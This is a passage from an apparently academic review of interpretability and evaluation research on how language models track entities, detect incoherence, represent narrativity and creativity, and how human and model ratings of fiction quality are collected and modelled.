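Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found little sign that a model updates its record of a scene as soon as it reads about a change, such as Anna moving the key. Their texts describe seven numbered boxes, then objects being added, removed or moved, and end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". At the last token of that phrase in CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of every object were right less than 30% of the time for objects the text had mentioned (chance is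 about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the phrase reached nearly 90% accuracy (chance is 50%).

The model therefore seems to collect the relevant facts only when something requires them. A failed probe can't prove that the model lacks a full record, but Tang and colleagues also looked for one at the end of the last operation and found no better evidence there.

The model adds an object in much the same way as it makes the original binding, but it removes one by marking the object's name with what the researchers call a remove tag, which makes the object less likely to appear in any later answer. When they erased the tag at the object's name in an early layer, the model listed the object again. Erasing the equivalent information at the box's number had no effect, so the tag that affects the answer is attached to the object and works regardless of which box the object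 came from.

From this, the researchers predicted three kinds of mistake and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Text removes a hat from a box that never held it; the hat is in another box | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| Text removes a peach, then puts it in a different box | 62% | 1% |

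Erasing the tag in the best single layer brought the missing object back in 59 to 74% of failures in the first two situations. It worked less well in the third, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

All three have counterparts in fiction. For example, Anna might burn one of two letters, or a character might leave the house and come back. The results suggest stories worth testing, but they don't show that models make these mistakes in prose. They also show that a mechanistic study can find errors an ordinary test misses. In the original box texts, no two boxes held the same object, so a model that removed an object from every box still got the right answer.

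Tang and colleagues haven't found the full circuit for removal. A tag on "key" alone would suppress the key in the box as well as in the drawer, so another mechanism must help when an object moves. They found signs of a weaker mechanism that responds to particular boxes.

Swapping two objects shows more clearly how a model handles changes. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used texts that place a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then swap the contents of R and S. When asked what Box R contains, the model should answer "sock". They argue that the model keeps the original box-object pairs and changes only which pair it retrieves from. On their account, the model starts with the label for the first pair when asked about R, switches to the label for the second because of the swap, and retrieves "sock" from the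 sentence that originally placed it in Box S.

Two results from Gemma 2 9B support this. Patching at the end of the swap sentence affected the answer less than patching at the last token before the answer, as one would expect if the model does most of the computation late. The researchers also copied attention patterns from a text where the answer was in a different position. Doing this in one group of heads raised the logit of the object at that position in the original text by 6.79 and the logit of the other text's answer by only 0.26. These heads therefore direct the model to a position rather than carrying the answer themselves.

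Oh and Demberg found that 38 of the model's 672 attention heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about chance for three objects. But accuracy overstates how complete this circuit is, because the right object's average lead over the other candidates fell from 8.87 logits in the full model to 2.76 with only the 38 heads. Circuits of 40 to 83 heads recovered most or all of the accuracy of three other Gemma and Llama models. However, attention matched the labels differently in the two families, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

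If models also work this way when they write, their representation of the scene may not be up to date between mentions of the key. The important moment would be just before a word that depends on the key's location.

### People and models on more natural stories

Numbered boxes resemble a logic puzzle more than a story. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) uses stories in which someone tidies her room, moves keys or postcards between places such as a bag and a drawer, and sometimes glances out of the window. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

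The researchers tested 48 people on the first four levels. People were right 75.3% of the time when they had to supply the object's final location and 79.3% of the time when they chose between two options. Accuracy on the first task fell from 87.2% at the simplest level to 65.0% at the fourth. How recently the story had mentioned the object didn't explain the decline.

The models read a story followed by one of two continuations, such as Emma picking up the wallet "from the box" or "from the bag". A model was counted as right if it gave the consistent continuation a higher probability. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, barely above chance, to 89.6% at 12 billion. It had reached human accuracy by 410 million. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right, even at the highest level. Replacing the objects with invented words changed accuracy by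 at most three percentage points, so the models weren't relying on where people usually keep objects such as keys.

Comparing models with people needs some care, because people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to answer, while a model can attend to every word of the story as it answers. The researchers also excluded participants who scored below 50% on a task, which raises the human average. A model could get some test items right without tracking the object. In one published example, a photo goes into a bag, and the wrong continuation has it coming out of a drawer the story never mentioned, so a model could choose correctly by preferring any place already in the text. Other items are better, because the wrong place is one where the object used to be.

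The stories are also less varied than they sound, because a program made them by filling templates from lists of six names, twelve objects and four places. This gives every question a definite answer and prevents models from answering by recitation, but the study tests only whether models can follow many versions of one kind of story.

### How far this is from fiction

All of these experiments test reading. They use a question, or an unfinished sentence about a particular box, to prompt the model to retrieve a fact. Drożdż and Heilbron come closest to testing writing, because they measure how probable a consistent continuation is, but they supply both continuations. A model that is writing has to bring up the fact itself. It can also avoid an error about a difficult fact by never mentioning the key again, though this may disappoint a reader who was waiting for the key.

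The stories also state nearly every fact the model needs. A novelist might write that Anna keeps the key in her coat and, a page later, that her sister has borrowed the coat. The reader then knows that the key went with the coat, although the novelist never mentions it. The binding experiments change labels on words like "drawer", but this story has no equivalent word for the key's new location.

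A character in a novel is also more than a set of facts. Binding could explain how a model attaches "resentful" to Anna and "cheerful" to Ben, and researchers could measure this by checking whether the model gives a bitter remark to Anna. That test wouldn't explain how the model makes the remark sound like her, why she resents Ben, or how she might forgive him over three chapters. Motive and change depend on many passages, and readers can reasonably disagree about them, so they lack the clear right answers that made entity tracking attractive.

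### Changing a binding while the model writes

Researchers could still test whether binding IDs affect what a model writes. They would give the model the first two sentences of the story and ask it to write the next scene, in which Anna comes back for the key and Ben for the letter. In half the stories, the key would be in the vase and the letter in the drawer, so that a general association between keys and drawers couldn't explain the result.

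Before the model starts writing, the researchers would swap the binding labels at "drawer" and "vase", using a difference they estimated from other stories. They would need to do this only once, because the model attends to the same stored activations for every word it writes. If the labels guide writing, Anna should take the key out of the vase.

The study needs four groups of scenes. The first has no intervention. In the second, the researchers exchange the labels on the places. In the third, they exchange the labels on both the places and the objects, which should cancel out. The fourth uses random vectors of the same length. Before generating any scenes, the researchers should check that exchanging the labels on the places alone reverses the model's answers to direct questions.

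Two people who don't know which group a scene belongs to would then find the first mention of the key's location. They would count a contradiction if that location conflicts with the opening and nothing in the scene has moved the key. Only the first mention should count, because once the model has written that the key was in the vase, it may repeat that location to stay consistent with its own text. They should also record which wrong location appears. If the exchange works as predicted, the key should appear in the letter's location. If the key also appears in unrelated places, such as a pocket or under a doormat, more often than usual, the intervention has probably damaged the model's memory of the scene more generally.

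Counting contradictions takes much less work than rating quality. Suppose that 5% of normal scenes contain a contradiction and that the exchange raises this to 15%. To detect the increase at 5% significance and 80% power, each group needs about 140 scenes that mention the key's location. If 60% of scenes mention it, the model has to write about 230 scenes per group.

If the exchange reverses the model's answers but leaves its scenes consistent, the model must use some other information when it writes, and researchers can't apply the question-answering results to fiction. If the exchange does produce the predicted contradictions, researchers can make the task harder in stages. They could add several pages between the opening and Anna's return, to see whether the labels fade as they did with filler. They could also restore the third sentence and patch "while Ben watched" with activations from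 a story where Ben was asleep. In the normal story, Ben should go to the drawer and find it empty. After the patch, he should search for the key or ask Anna where it is.

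## Coherence and story form

A story can keep every object in the right place and still be incoherent. For example, Mary might be a vegetarian on the first page and order a cheeseburger on the second. The sentence about her order would be fine in another story, but here it conflicts with the earlier description of her. Coherence is therefore a property of a whole passage, and so is narrativity, the degree to which a text has the properties of a story.

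### Stories that contradict themselves

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 pairs of short stories to place incoherence at a specific point in the text. Eighteen pairs came from psychological research on reading, and the team wrote the other seven with help from the language model Claude. The two versions of a story share an introduction, an ending and a target sentence, such as the one in which Mary orders the cheeseburger. They differ only in an earlier passage, which conflicts with the target sentence in one version but not in the other.

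The target sentence has the same words in both versions, so any difference in its activations must come from the text before it. The researchers trained linear probes to tell the versions apart, some at the last token of that sentence and others at the last token of the story. They also asked each model to rate the coherence of every story from 1 to 7, using 30 prompt variants.

| Model | Probe at target sentence | Probe at end of story | Rating of coherent versions | Rating of incoherent versions |
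|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

At the target sentence, the probes were right at least 80% of the time in every model. By the end of the story, accuracy dropped to 60–68% in the four smaller models. With only 50 stories, 60% could be due to chance.

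The ratings separated the versions poorly. Only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B rated the coherent versions more than a point higher on average. (The paper gives the gap for Llama 3.1 70B as 1.66, which doesn't match the averages it prints.) When the researchers asked about quality instead, the gap was at most 0.39 points. True-or-false questions about coherence didn't help either. The last two models in the table reason before they answer, and they sometimes reported faults that weren't there. Qwen3 8B, for example, called it odd that a character did extra workouts before and after his walks.

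The ratings may understate what the models can do. One of the three wordings of the coherence question was "Rate the quality of the story" on a scale from poor to high coherence, which confuses quality with coherence.

The paper also reports that models are more sensitive to an event that doesn't suit its setting, such as old jeans in a formal restaurant, than to a character who acts out of character. It suggests that models rely more on general world knowledge than on what the story has established. The probe results support this, though they come from only 10 pairs of one kind and 15 of the other. The evidence from perplexity is weaker than it looks, because perplexity rose by a larger amount for conflicts with the setting, but those sentences were already harder to predict. In the 18 original pairs, the average perplexity of the incoherent versions was 1.5 to 2.2 times that of the coherent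 ones for conflicts of character, and 1.5 to 2.1 times for conflicts with the setting.

### Encoding a flaw without reporting it

A model encodes the flaw in the sense that its activations for Mary's order differ depending on whether she is a vegetarian. This requires much less than recognizing a mistake. Researchers choose which token the probe reads and train it on labelled examples, so it only has to find some consistent difference. To give the story a low rating, the model has to find the conflict without being given its location, make that information available when it writes the number, and lower the rating because of it. A failure at any of these steps would lead to poor ratings even if the probe were accurate.

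The drop in probe accuracy by the end of the story suggests that the information isn't carried forward. But de Langis and colleagues point out that it may stay at the target sentence, where attention heads can still retrieve it, much as facts about objects stay in place until they are needed to answer a question. They also note that Llama 3.1 70B, whose ratings best separate the versions, does well on the probe at the end of the story. However, Qwen2.5 72B does equally well on that probe and its ratings differ by only 0.68 points, so having the information at the end is evidently not enough for a model's ratings to separate the versions well.

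The probe may also be detecting surprise rather than incoherence. A vegetarian with a cheeseburger is unexpected, but so is a good plot twist. The paper acknowledges that its stories can't separate surprise from incoherence, because doing so would require versions that are surprising but coherent.

The Dutch stories of Takmaz and colleagues, such as the one about Megan's apple, present the problem in reverse, because some incoherent versions make a word less surprising by mentioning it earlier. A probe that sorted activations into the study's four kinds of story was right 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This was its best result on the test stories over 40 rounds of training, so it slightly overstates the probe's accuracy. Most of its errors confused the coherent versions with the incoherent ones that mention the word earlier, so the activations seem to reflect matching words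 as well as coherence.

Takmaz and colleagues also ran a causal test, which the study of Mary did not include. They switched off 25 attention heads in a Dutch GPT-2 model, and the surprisal of "apple" changed in every version of the story except the one with no earlier mention of an apple. They interpret these heads as tracking links between the parts of a story, but heads that only copy earlier words could produce the same pattern.

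A similar test on Mary's story would copy the activations at the target sentence from the coherent run into the incoherent one. If the coherence rating rises, the model was using the information stored there. If it doesn't, the model may be ignoring the flaw, or it may be comparing the order directly with the earlier passage, which still describes Mary as a vegetarian.

A simpler test for a study of writing would be to stop the story at "Mary ordered the" and compare the logits of "cheeseburger" and "salad". The difference measures coherence at a specific point in the text, and it tests whether the model avoids the mistake rather than whether it can grade one. But this test covers only contradictions, one kind of incoherence.

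### Three ratings for how much a text is a story

Narrativity has no single location in a text, even in a carefully made pair of texts. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5, taken from the narrative theorist David Herman. Agency is high when one or two central figures appear throughout the passage. Event sequence is high when a reader could easily insert "then" between the actions. World is high when a reader can imagine being inside a single, unified place.

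The study used short passages from 18 genres, including fairy tales, novels, legal contracts and scientific abstracts. People had rated 394 of these passages, and three language models rated another 13,530. The models' overall scores correlated with the human scores at 0.88 to 0.90 on the 394 passages that people had rated.

The researchers then searched GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for components that are more active in more narrative text. They measured activity as the length of the output vector for attention heads and as the activation for neurons and SAE features, then averaged it over all the tokens in each passage. They kept every component whose average had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the language models' ratings. A rank correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same passages.

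To test the selected components, they switched off a whole set at once and measured the increase in loss, which is the model's average surprisal per token, on the 394 passages that people had rated. The score for a set is

score = rank correlation of (loss after ablation − loss before) with human-rated narrativity

A score near 1 means the ablation does more damage the more narrative the passage is. The table gives the size of each set in brackets.

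| Model | Attention heads | Neurons | SAE features | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −0.01 (2) | 0.84 (2,534) | 0.83 (695) | −0.04 to 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.13 (3) | 0.65 (3,470) | 0.86 (2,529) | −0.06 to 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 (28) | 0.65 (4,157) | 0.84 (1,211) | −0.06 to 0.04 |

### What happens when the components are missing

The researchers also tested how ablation affects writing. They built 450 pairs of prompts, such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher", and had two other language models rate the responses. They excluded GPT-2 because its writing was too incoherent.

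Removing the SAE features lowered Gemma's ratings by 1.86 points for agency, 1.40 for events and 1.27 for world, while removing random sets of the same size lowered them by 0.36 to 0.44. Llama's ratings fell by 1.53, 1.20 and 1.03, and the random sets had almost no effect. The models sometimes wrote an explanation instead of a story. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama without its agency features began, "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience". About 13 to 14% of the texts written without the features were repetitive or nearly empty, twice the rate under random ablation, but excluding these texts changed the effects by at most 0.11 points.

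Liu and colleagues compared how much benchmark accuracy fell when they removed the narrative features with how much it fell when they removed random features. In the table, a negative number means that removing the narrative features lowered accuracy more.

| Benchmark | Task | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze, English | choose the coherent ending of a story | −9.1 points | −6.4 points |
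| CosmosQA | infer causes and effects in personal stories | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| OpenBookQA (control) | answer questions about elementary science | +2.6 | −0.3 |

The researchers selected the features using only English text, but the effect on story endings also appeared in Russian, Chinese and Hindi in Gemma, though not in Llama. To test a theory that hallucination is a kind of storytelling, they also included three benchmarks of false or unsupported answers, which gave mixed results.

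The control matches CosmosQA well, because the model picks the letter of an answer in both, but it matches XStoryCloze less well, because there the model assigns probabilities to whole sentences of a story. Since the ablation makes story text harder to predict in general, in a better control the model would choose the last sentence of a recipe or a news report.

### What the narrative components may be

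Part of the correlation of 0.83 to 0.86 follows from how the researchers chose the features. A feature that is more active in stories contributes more to the model's activations there, so removing it takes more away from stories than from contracts. The random sets contain the same number of features, but those features don't tend to be more active in stories. A stricter control would remove features that track something simpler but also common in stories, such as past-tense verbs. The writing experiment is less open to this objection, because it measures what the model writes without the features.

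Some of the selected features may track something simple. A language model had earlier labelled nearly all of them for a public database. One Gemma feature, labelled "punctuation and sentence endings", had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity. Stories probably have shorter sentences than contracts, so a feature that responds to full stops would have a higher average in stories. Nearly identical labels about punctuation appeared under all three dimensions. Even so, classifiers given only the labels could predict a feature's dimension better than chance, so the labels contain some information about narrative.

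Language models also supplied all the ratings used to select components and all the ratings of the generated texts. The human ratings of the 394 passages are a useful but limited check on the selection, because most readers and most models will agree that a fairy tale is more narrative than a contract. Repeating the test within a single genre, such as short stories, would show whether the components track differences finer than genre.

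The sets are also very large. Gemma's contains 2,529 features, and because the researchers removed them together, the results don't show what any single feature does. The researchers also grouped the features by the dimension each correlated with most strongly and removed one group at a time. The table shows how much removing each group lowered Llama's ratings on story prompts.

| Features removed | Agency | Events | World |
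|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (416) | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Event sequence (414) | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| World (381) | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Removing the world features didn't lower the world rating more than the other two in either Llama or Gemma. Removing the agency features lowered the event rating more than removing the event features did. Liu and colleagues therefore claim only a partial match between Herman's theory and the models. The ratings may be hard to separate, since a text that loses its protagonist usually also loses its sequence of events.

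### A bicycle accident is a story

The rating instructions don't cover how good a passage is. With nothing removed, Llama answered the bicycle prompt with a story about someone who rides to the store, swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. The judges gave it 5 for agency, 5 for events and 4.5 for world, but few people would choose to read it. The opening paragraph of *A Tale of Two Cities*, by contrast, has no protagonist or sequence of actions, so it would probably get a low score.

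Narrativity is a reasonable target for studying why models slip from telling a story into explaining one, but a study of quality should hold it constant. A researcher who compares a vivid scene with a flat summary of the same events would probably find many of these components and could mistake them for the source of good prose.

### Features in a model trained to write books

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) at the company Pageshift Entertainment looked for more specific writing behaviours in their own 14-billion-parameter model. They had trained it on about 6,000 public-domain books, and it writes a detailed plan before the chapters.

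Their search was exploratory. A language model read 3,600 samples of the book model's output and proposed labels for recurring patterns, which the team reduced to 1,632. A language model then marked the words where each label applied, and the team looked for SAE features that were active there. After renaming the features according to the passages that activated them, they tested each one on pairs of possible next words. For a feature linked to conflict, the test measured how much it raised the logit of "conflict" relative to "peace". They kept six behaviours:

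| Behaviour | Cases | Average effect on the logit difference | Cases with the expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 24 | +0.85 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 24 | +0.53 | 83% |
| Investigating a hidden truth | 32 | +0.14 | 62% |
| Survival at a cost | 64 | +0.14 | 61% |
| Secrets and uncanny clues | 32 | +0.02 | 44% |
| Explaining how a plot develops | 216 | +0.02 | 53% |

These are causal tests, but only the first two effects are substantial. An increase of 0.85 makes the expected word about 2.3 times as likely relative to the alternative, while an increase of 0.02 makes it 2% more likely. The feature for secrets favoured "secret" over "ordinary" but also "romance" over "conspiracy". Zierstek and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features, so it is hard to tell how large an effect would arise by chance. They also describe the method as adding a feature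 to the activations, whereas the reported scores come from removing one.

Even the strongest result concerns the choice of a single word, so a feature that merely promoted words like "danger" and "conflict" would pass the test without making any premise more gripping. The team argues that the conflict feature does more than this because it is active in prose that raises the stakes, but where a feature is active is not evidence of its effects. Some of the features may not belong to fiction, because the book model's plans include a short blurb with a "narrative hook" and an abstract paragraph about the book's "archetype", and the team describes several features in the same terms.

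The paper's existing evaluation could be used for a better test. It checks first chapters for properties such as whether the opening situation turns into a live problem, but the team didn't connect these checks to the features. They could remove the conflict feature while the model writes the chapter, leave the plan unchanged, and see whether fewer chapters pass. Removing equally active features unrelated to conflict would show whether any drop was specific to the conflict feature.

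## Ratings by readers, experts and models as targets

The story about the bicycle accident scored almost full marks for narrativity, but researchers need ratings to find out whether it is good. Ratings are the only target that directly measures opinions about quality, so every other target needs separate evidence that readers care about it. However, a rating depends on who gives it and how researchers ask the question.

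### Choosing how to ask

Readers can score each text on a scale or choose between two texts. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five datasets of rated stories, whose readers used five-, seven- or ten-point scales or answered 14 yes-or-no questions. On a scale, one reader may never go below 4 while another uses every number. Marco and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each reader's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. But this makes a reader who found every story mediocre look the same as one who loved some and hated others.

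Choosing between two texts avoids the problem of scales. It takes more comparisons, since 50 stories form 1,225 pairs, and it can't show that both stories are bad. Researchers rarely need every pair, because the Bradley–Terry model can estimate a score for each text from a sample of choices. If texts A and B have scores *a* and *b*, then

P(reader prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A text whose score is 1 higher than another's should win about 73% of the time.

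Ratings of single expressions, as in the study of n-gram novelty by Saakyan and colleagues, are tied to specific places in the text, unlike a rating of a whole story. However, a passage can be bad even if it is full of good phrases.

Raters should know a text's genre, for the reasons Walton gave, but not who wrote it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed 21 writers who had learned after blind comparisons that a model wrote text they preferred. Some began to question their criteria for good writing. Others put more weight on the writing process and the writer's intent. If they had known the source beforehand, their ratings would have reflected those views as well as the text.

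### Trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the largest comparison of expert and lay opinion. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, and three language models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. The same writers and 516 college-educated general readers then made blind choices between human and AI excerpts. No writer judged their own work. In one condition, the models had only a prompt with instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers had fine-tuned ChatGPT on the imitated author's complete works.

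| Readers | AI text from | Odds ratio for quality | Chose the AI text | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | prompting | 0.13 | about 27% | 0.41 |
| General readers | prompting | 1.82 | about 57% | 0.08 |
| Trained writers | fine-tuning | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General readers | fine-tuning | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. An odds ratio of 5.42 suggests that readers chose the AI text 84% of the time, but the paper estimates 70%. Both figures can be correct if each comparison entered the analysis twice, once for each excerpt, because this squares the odds (0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33, and 2.33² = 5.4). The table's percentages for prompted text therefore come from the square roots of the odds ratios. Chakrabarty and Dhillon seem to use the same experiment with fewer general readers, and they report that experts preferred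 the human text to prompted AI text in 82.7% of cases. They may have counted each panel's majority instead of individual votes.

Kappa measures how much more often two readers agree than they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For prompted text, two trained writers agreed on about 77% of pairs. Their overall preference for human text would by itself have led them to agree on 61%, which gives a kappa of 0.41. Two general readers agreed on about 55% of pairs, compared with the 51% expected by chance.

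Averaging over more readers helps. If *k* is the agreement between two readers, the reliability of an average over *n* readers is approximately

reliability = *nk* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*k*)

To reach 0.8 on prompted text, a study needs 6 trained writers or 46 general readers per comparison. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support rather than fiction, shows how averaging ratings can raise agreement. On one scale, agreement between lay raters was only 0.27, but agreement between the lay average and the expert average was 0.53. Because of this effect, a model can agree with an expert average more closely than the experts agree with each other without being a better judge than they are.

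According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay judges explaining their choices mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a text was easy to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and particular literary devices. The experts' higher agreement doesn't prove that they were right, since they had similar training and were comparing AI text with work by their own group.

Their preference may also have depended on recognising the habits of AI prose. A commercial detector identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The higher a prompted excerpt's detection score, the less likely trained writers were to choose it, and clichés explained part of this effect. General readers' choices depended much less on the detection score. A probe trained on the experts' ratings of such pairs could therefore succeed by detecting AI text.

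Agreement is often higher in other studies. In *RAVEL* (2026), two trained raters, who each scored nine models' answers to the same instruction, reached a kappa of 0.71. Agreement depends on how much the texts differ. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), all three readers of Korean essays gave each of four models a higher average score than the students. However, they ranked the models differently and agreed less about creativity than about total scores. A mechanistic study usually compares one model with and without a single component, so agreement is likely to be at the low end.

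Agreement scores also depend on the version of kappa used. Saakyan and colleagues report 0.78 for the novelty of expressions, using a version that assumes chance agreement of 50%. Their writers marked only 7% of expressions as novel, and two writers marking at random at that rate would score 0.74.

### What models learn from ratings

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers train models to predict them. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used votes on stories in a Reddit forum where people answer writing prompts as the ratings. They kept pairs in which the story with clearly more votes was posted later, so that extra time on the site couldn't explain its lead. The preferred story was still the longer one in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. A small model trained without this last step strongly preferred the longer story.

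On 2,480 test pairs, the best trained models chose the more popular story 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested, reached 73% without training. The researchers then generated 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts and asked crowd workers to compare the stories that the trained model ranked best and worst. The workers preferred the top-ranked story in 57% of cases and the bottom-ranked one in 41%, which is a weak result for the two extremes of 64 stories, though Claude did no better than chance.

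In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) built the Writing Quality Benchmark from five sets of comparisons. They trained their own reward model on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, scoring each one before and after. The table shows how often three systems picked the text that people preferred.

| Dataset | Texts compared | Judges | Reward model | AI detector | GPT-4o |
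|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | human and AI | experts | 99.8% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice | human and AI, or two AI | experts | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| LAMP | AI drafts and expert edits | experts | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic | two human | experts | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena | two AI | crowd | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |

The reward model's average is 74.3%, but it falls to 67.9% without Synthetic Mirror, a dataset on which a detector that doesn't measure quality gets a perfect score. GPT-4o preferred the AI text in Synthetic Mirror almost every time. OpenAI's later o3 scored much higher than GPT-4o overall (64.3% against 40.9%), so results for older judges may not apply to newer ones.

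In a separate test, nine professional writers ranked drafts and edited versions. An individual writer preferred the text with the higher reward score only 55% of the time when the two scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Small changes in the score are therefore poor evidence that a reader would notice a difference. The score also transfers imperfectly to other kinds of text. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found that it correlated only weakly with people's judgements of whether a text was "slop" (0.25 for news articles and 0.15 for another collection).

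A later version of the reward model shows how an author's reputation can affect a score. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu wanted the model to recognise better human writing, so they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each assigned a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, each assigned 7.5. Nobody had rated these paragraphs individually. A component that raises this model's score may therefore be responding to anything that distinguishes award-winning authors, including their subjects or the period in which they wrote.

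### Predicting a rating from the writer's activations

A rating is a single score for a finished story. The stories in *LitBench* average 550 words, so each rating covers several hundred token choices. The rating also comes from outside the model that wrote the story, so researchers can't trace it back through that model's layers as they can a logit. They need a substitute they can compute from activations.

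A probe is the simplest substitute. Researchers run rated stories through a model, average each story's activations over its tokens, and train the probe to predict the rating. If people wrote the stories, the probe describes the model as a reader. To study the model as a writer, researchers need ratings of its own stories. They can collect the activations after generation, because a transformer computes the same activations when it receives the original prompt and its own story as input.

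There are usually far fewer rated stories than numbers in an activation. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers at each position, so a linear probe can fit almost any ratings of a few hundred stories perfectly, even random ones. The probe should therefore be judged only on new stories, written for new prompts so that it can't rely on topic. It should also predict their ratings better than story length and an AI detector's score do.

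Noise in the ratings limits how well any probe can predict them. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the ratings' reliability. For one general reader's ratings, with agreement of 0.08, that is √0.08, or about 0.28. For the average of three trained writers' ratings, with agreement of 0.41, it is about 0.82. A weak result may therefore reflect disagreement among the raters more than anything about the model. No probe result, however strong, shows that the model uses the information when it writes.

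### Explaining a reward model's score

In a reward model, the score is an output, so researchers can patch and ablate components and measure the effect directly. For their main version, Fein and colleagues added a linear layer to the last hidden state of a language model and retrained the whole network to minimise

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

where *r*₁ is the score of the preferred story and *r*₂ that of the other. The loss is small when the preferred story scores much higher. The score requires a single forward pass, which makes it far cheaper to study than human ratings.

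The components found this way are still part of the judge, not the writer, and even one model can behave differently in the two roles. Nik Khah found that post-training made models' stories more predictable, but detected no shift toward preferring predictable stories when the same models acted as judges. The test covered only two families of 7-billion-parameter models, with ten prompts in its main part, so it could have missed a small shift.

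A judge can influence a writer when developers use its preferences for training. Researchers then want to know which properties the training rewards. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat a reward as a compressed sum of many concepts. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on measure how strongly a text expresses each concept, then

ln P(text after training) = ln P(text before) + (1/β)(ln *c*₁ + ln *c*₂ + …) + constant

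where β controls how close the model must stay to its starting point. The formula assumes that the concepts are independent, which often fails. When the researchers targeted one style of formatting, such as bold text, others usually changed with it.

Bhalla and colleagues identified the concepts by looking for SAE features that were more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones in Dolci, an open preference dataset. They found a small group of requests for taboo fan fiction in which the data favoured questionable material, and training on the dataset made the model produce more of it. Their attempts to prevent the increase had no statistically reliable effect. They also amplified a poetic tone in creative writing by adding it to the reward.

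Neither result shows what makes one story better than another, but researchers could apply the method to the pairs in *LitBench*. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, they noticed that winning stories often had twists, punchlines or wordplay. A feature comparison could test how much of the preference for a story comes from these.

### A direction for creativity

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity*, looked for creativity inside the writing model without training on any ratings. They took 500 creative-writing prompts and had GPT-4o rewrite them to be uncreative. They then ran both sets through Llama3-8B and computed

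direction = average activation for creative prompts − average activation for uncreative prompts

at layer 8, scaled to a length of 1. A story's creativity score is the average cosine similarity between this direction and the activations as the model writes. To steer the model, they added three times the direction to the layer's output.

Llama models asked to rate stories from 0 to 9 gave most of them about 7. Scoring the stories by how closely the models' activations matched the direction separated them much better. Stories from creative prompts scored higher than those from uncreative prompts, and steering raised the scores of stories from uncreative prompts. However, adding a direction to an activation normally makes the two more similar, so the increase under steering is weak evidence that the stories improved.

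The researchers tested agreement with human judgement on pairs of stories from the same uncreative prompt, one written with steering and one without. Llama3-70B did about as well as a human annotator at picking the steered story as more creative, with agreement above 70%. Llama3-8B did poorly. This is evidence that steering changed the text in a way a reader noticed. The researchers also say that their score closely matches human judgement, but this test doesn't compare the scores of individual stories with human ratings of them.

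The prompts suggest what the direction may represent:

| Creative prompt | Uncreative version |
|---|---|
| A space tanker crashes and spills its cargo | The tanker delivers its cargo without incident |
| The speaker sometimes feels close to death | The speaker sometimes feels tired |
| Islanders are angry that visitors have entered sacred waters | The islanders don't care |

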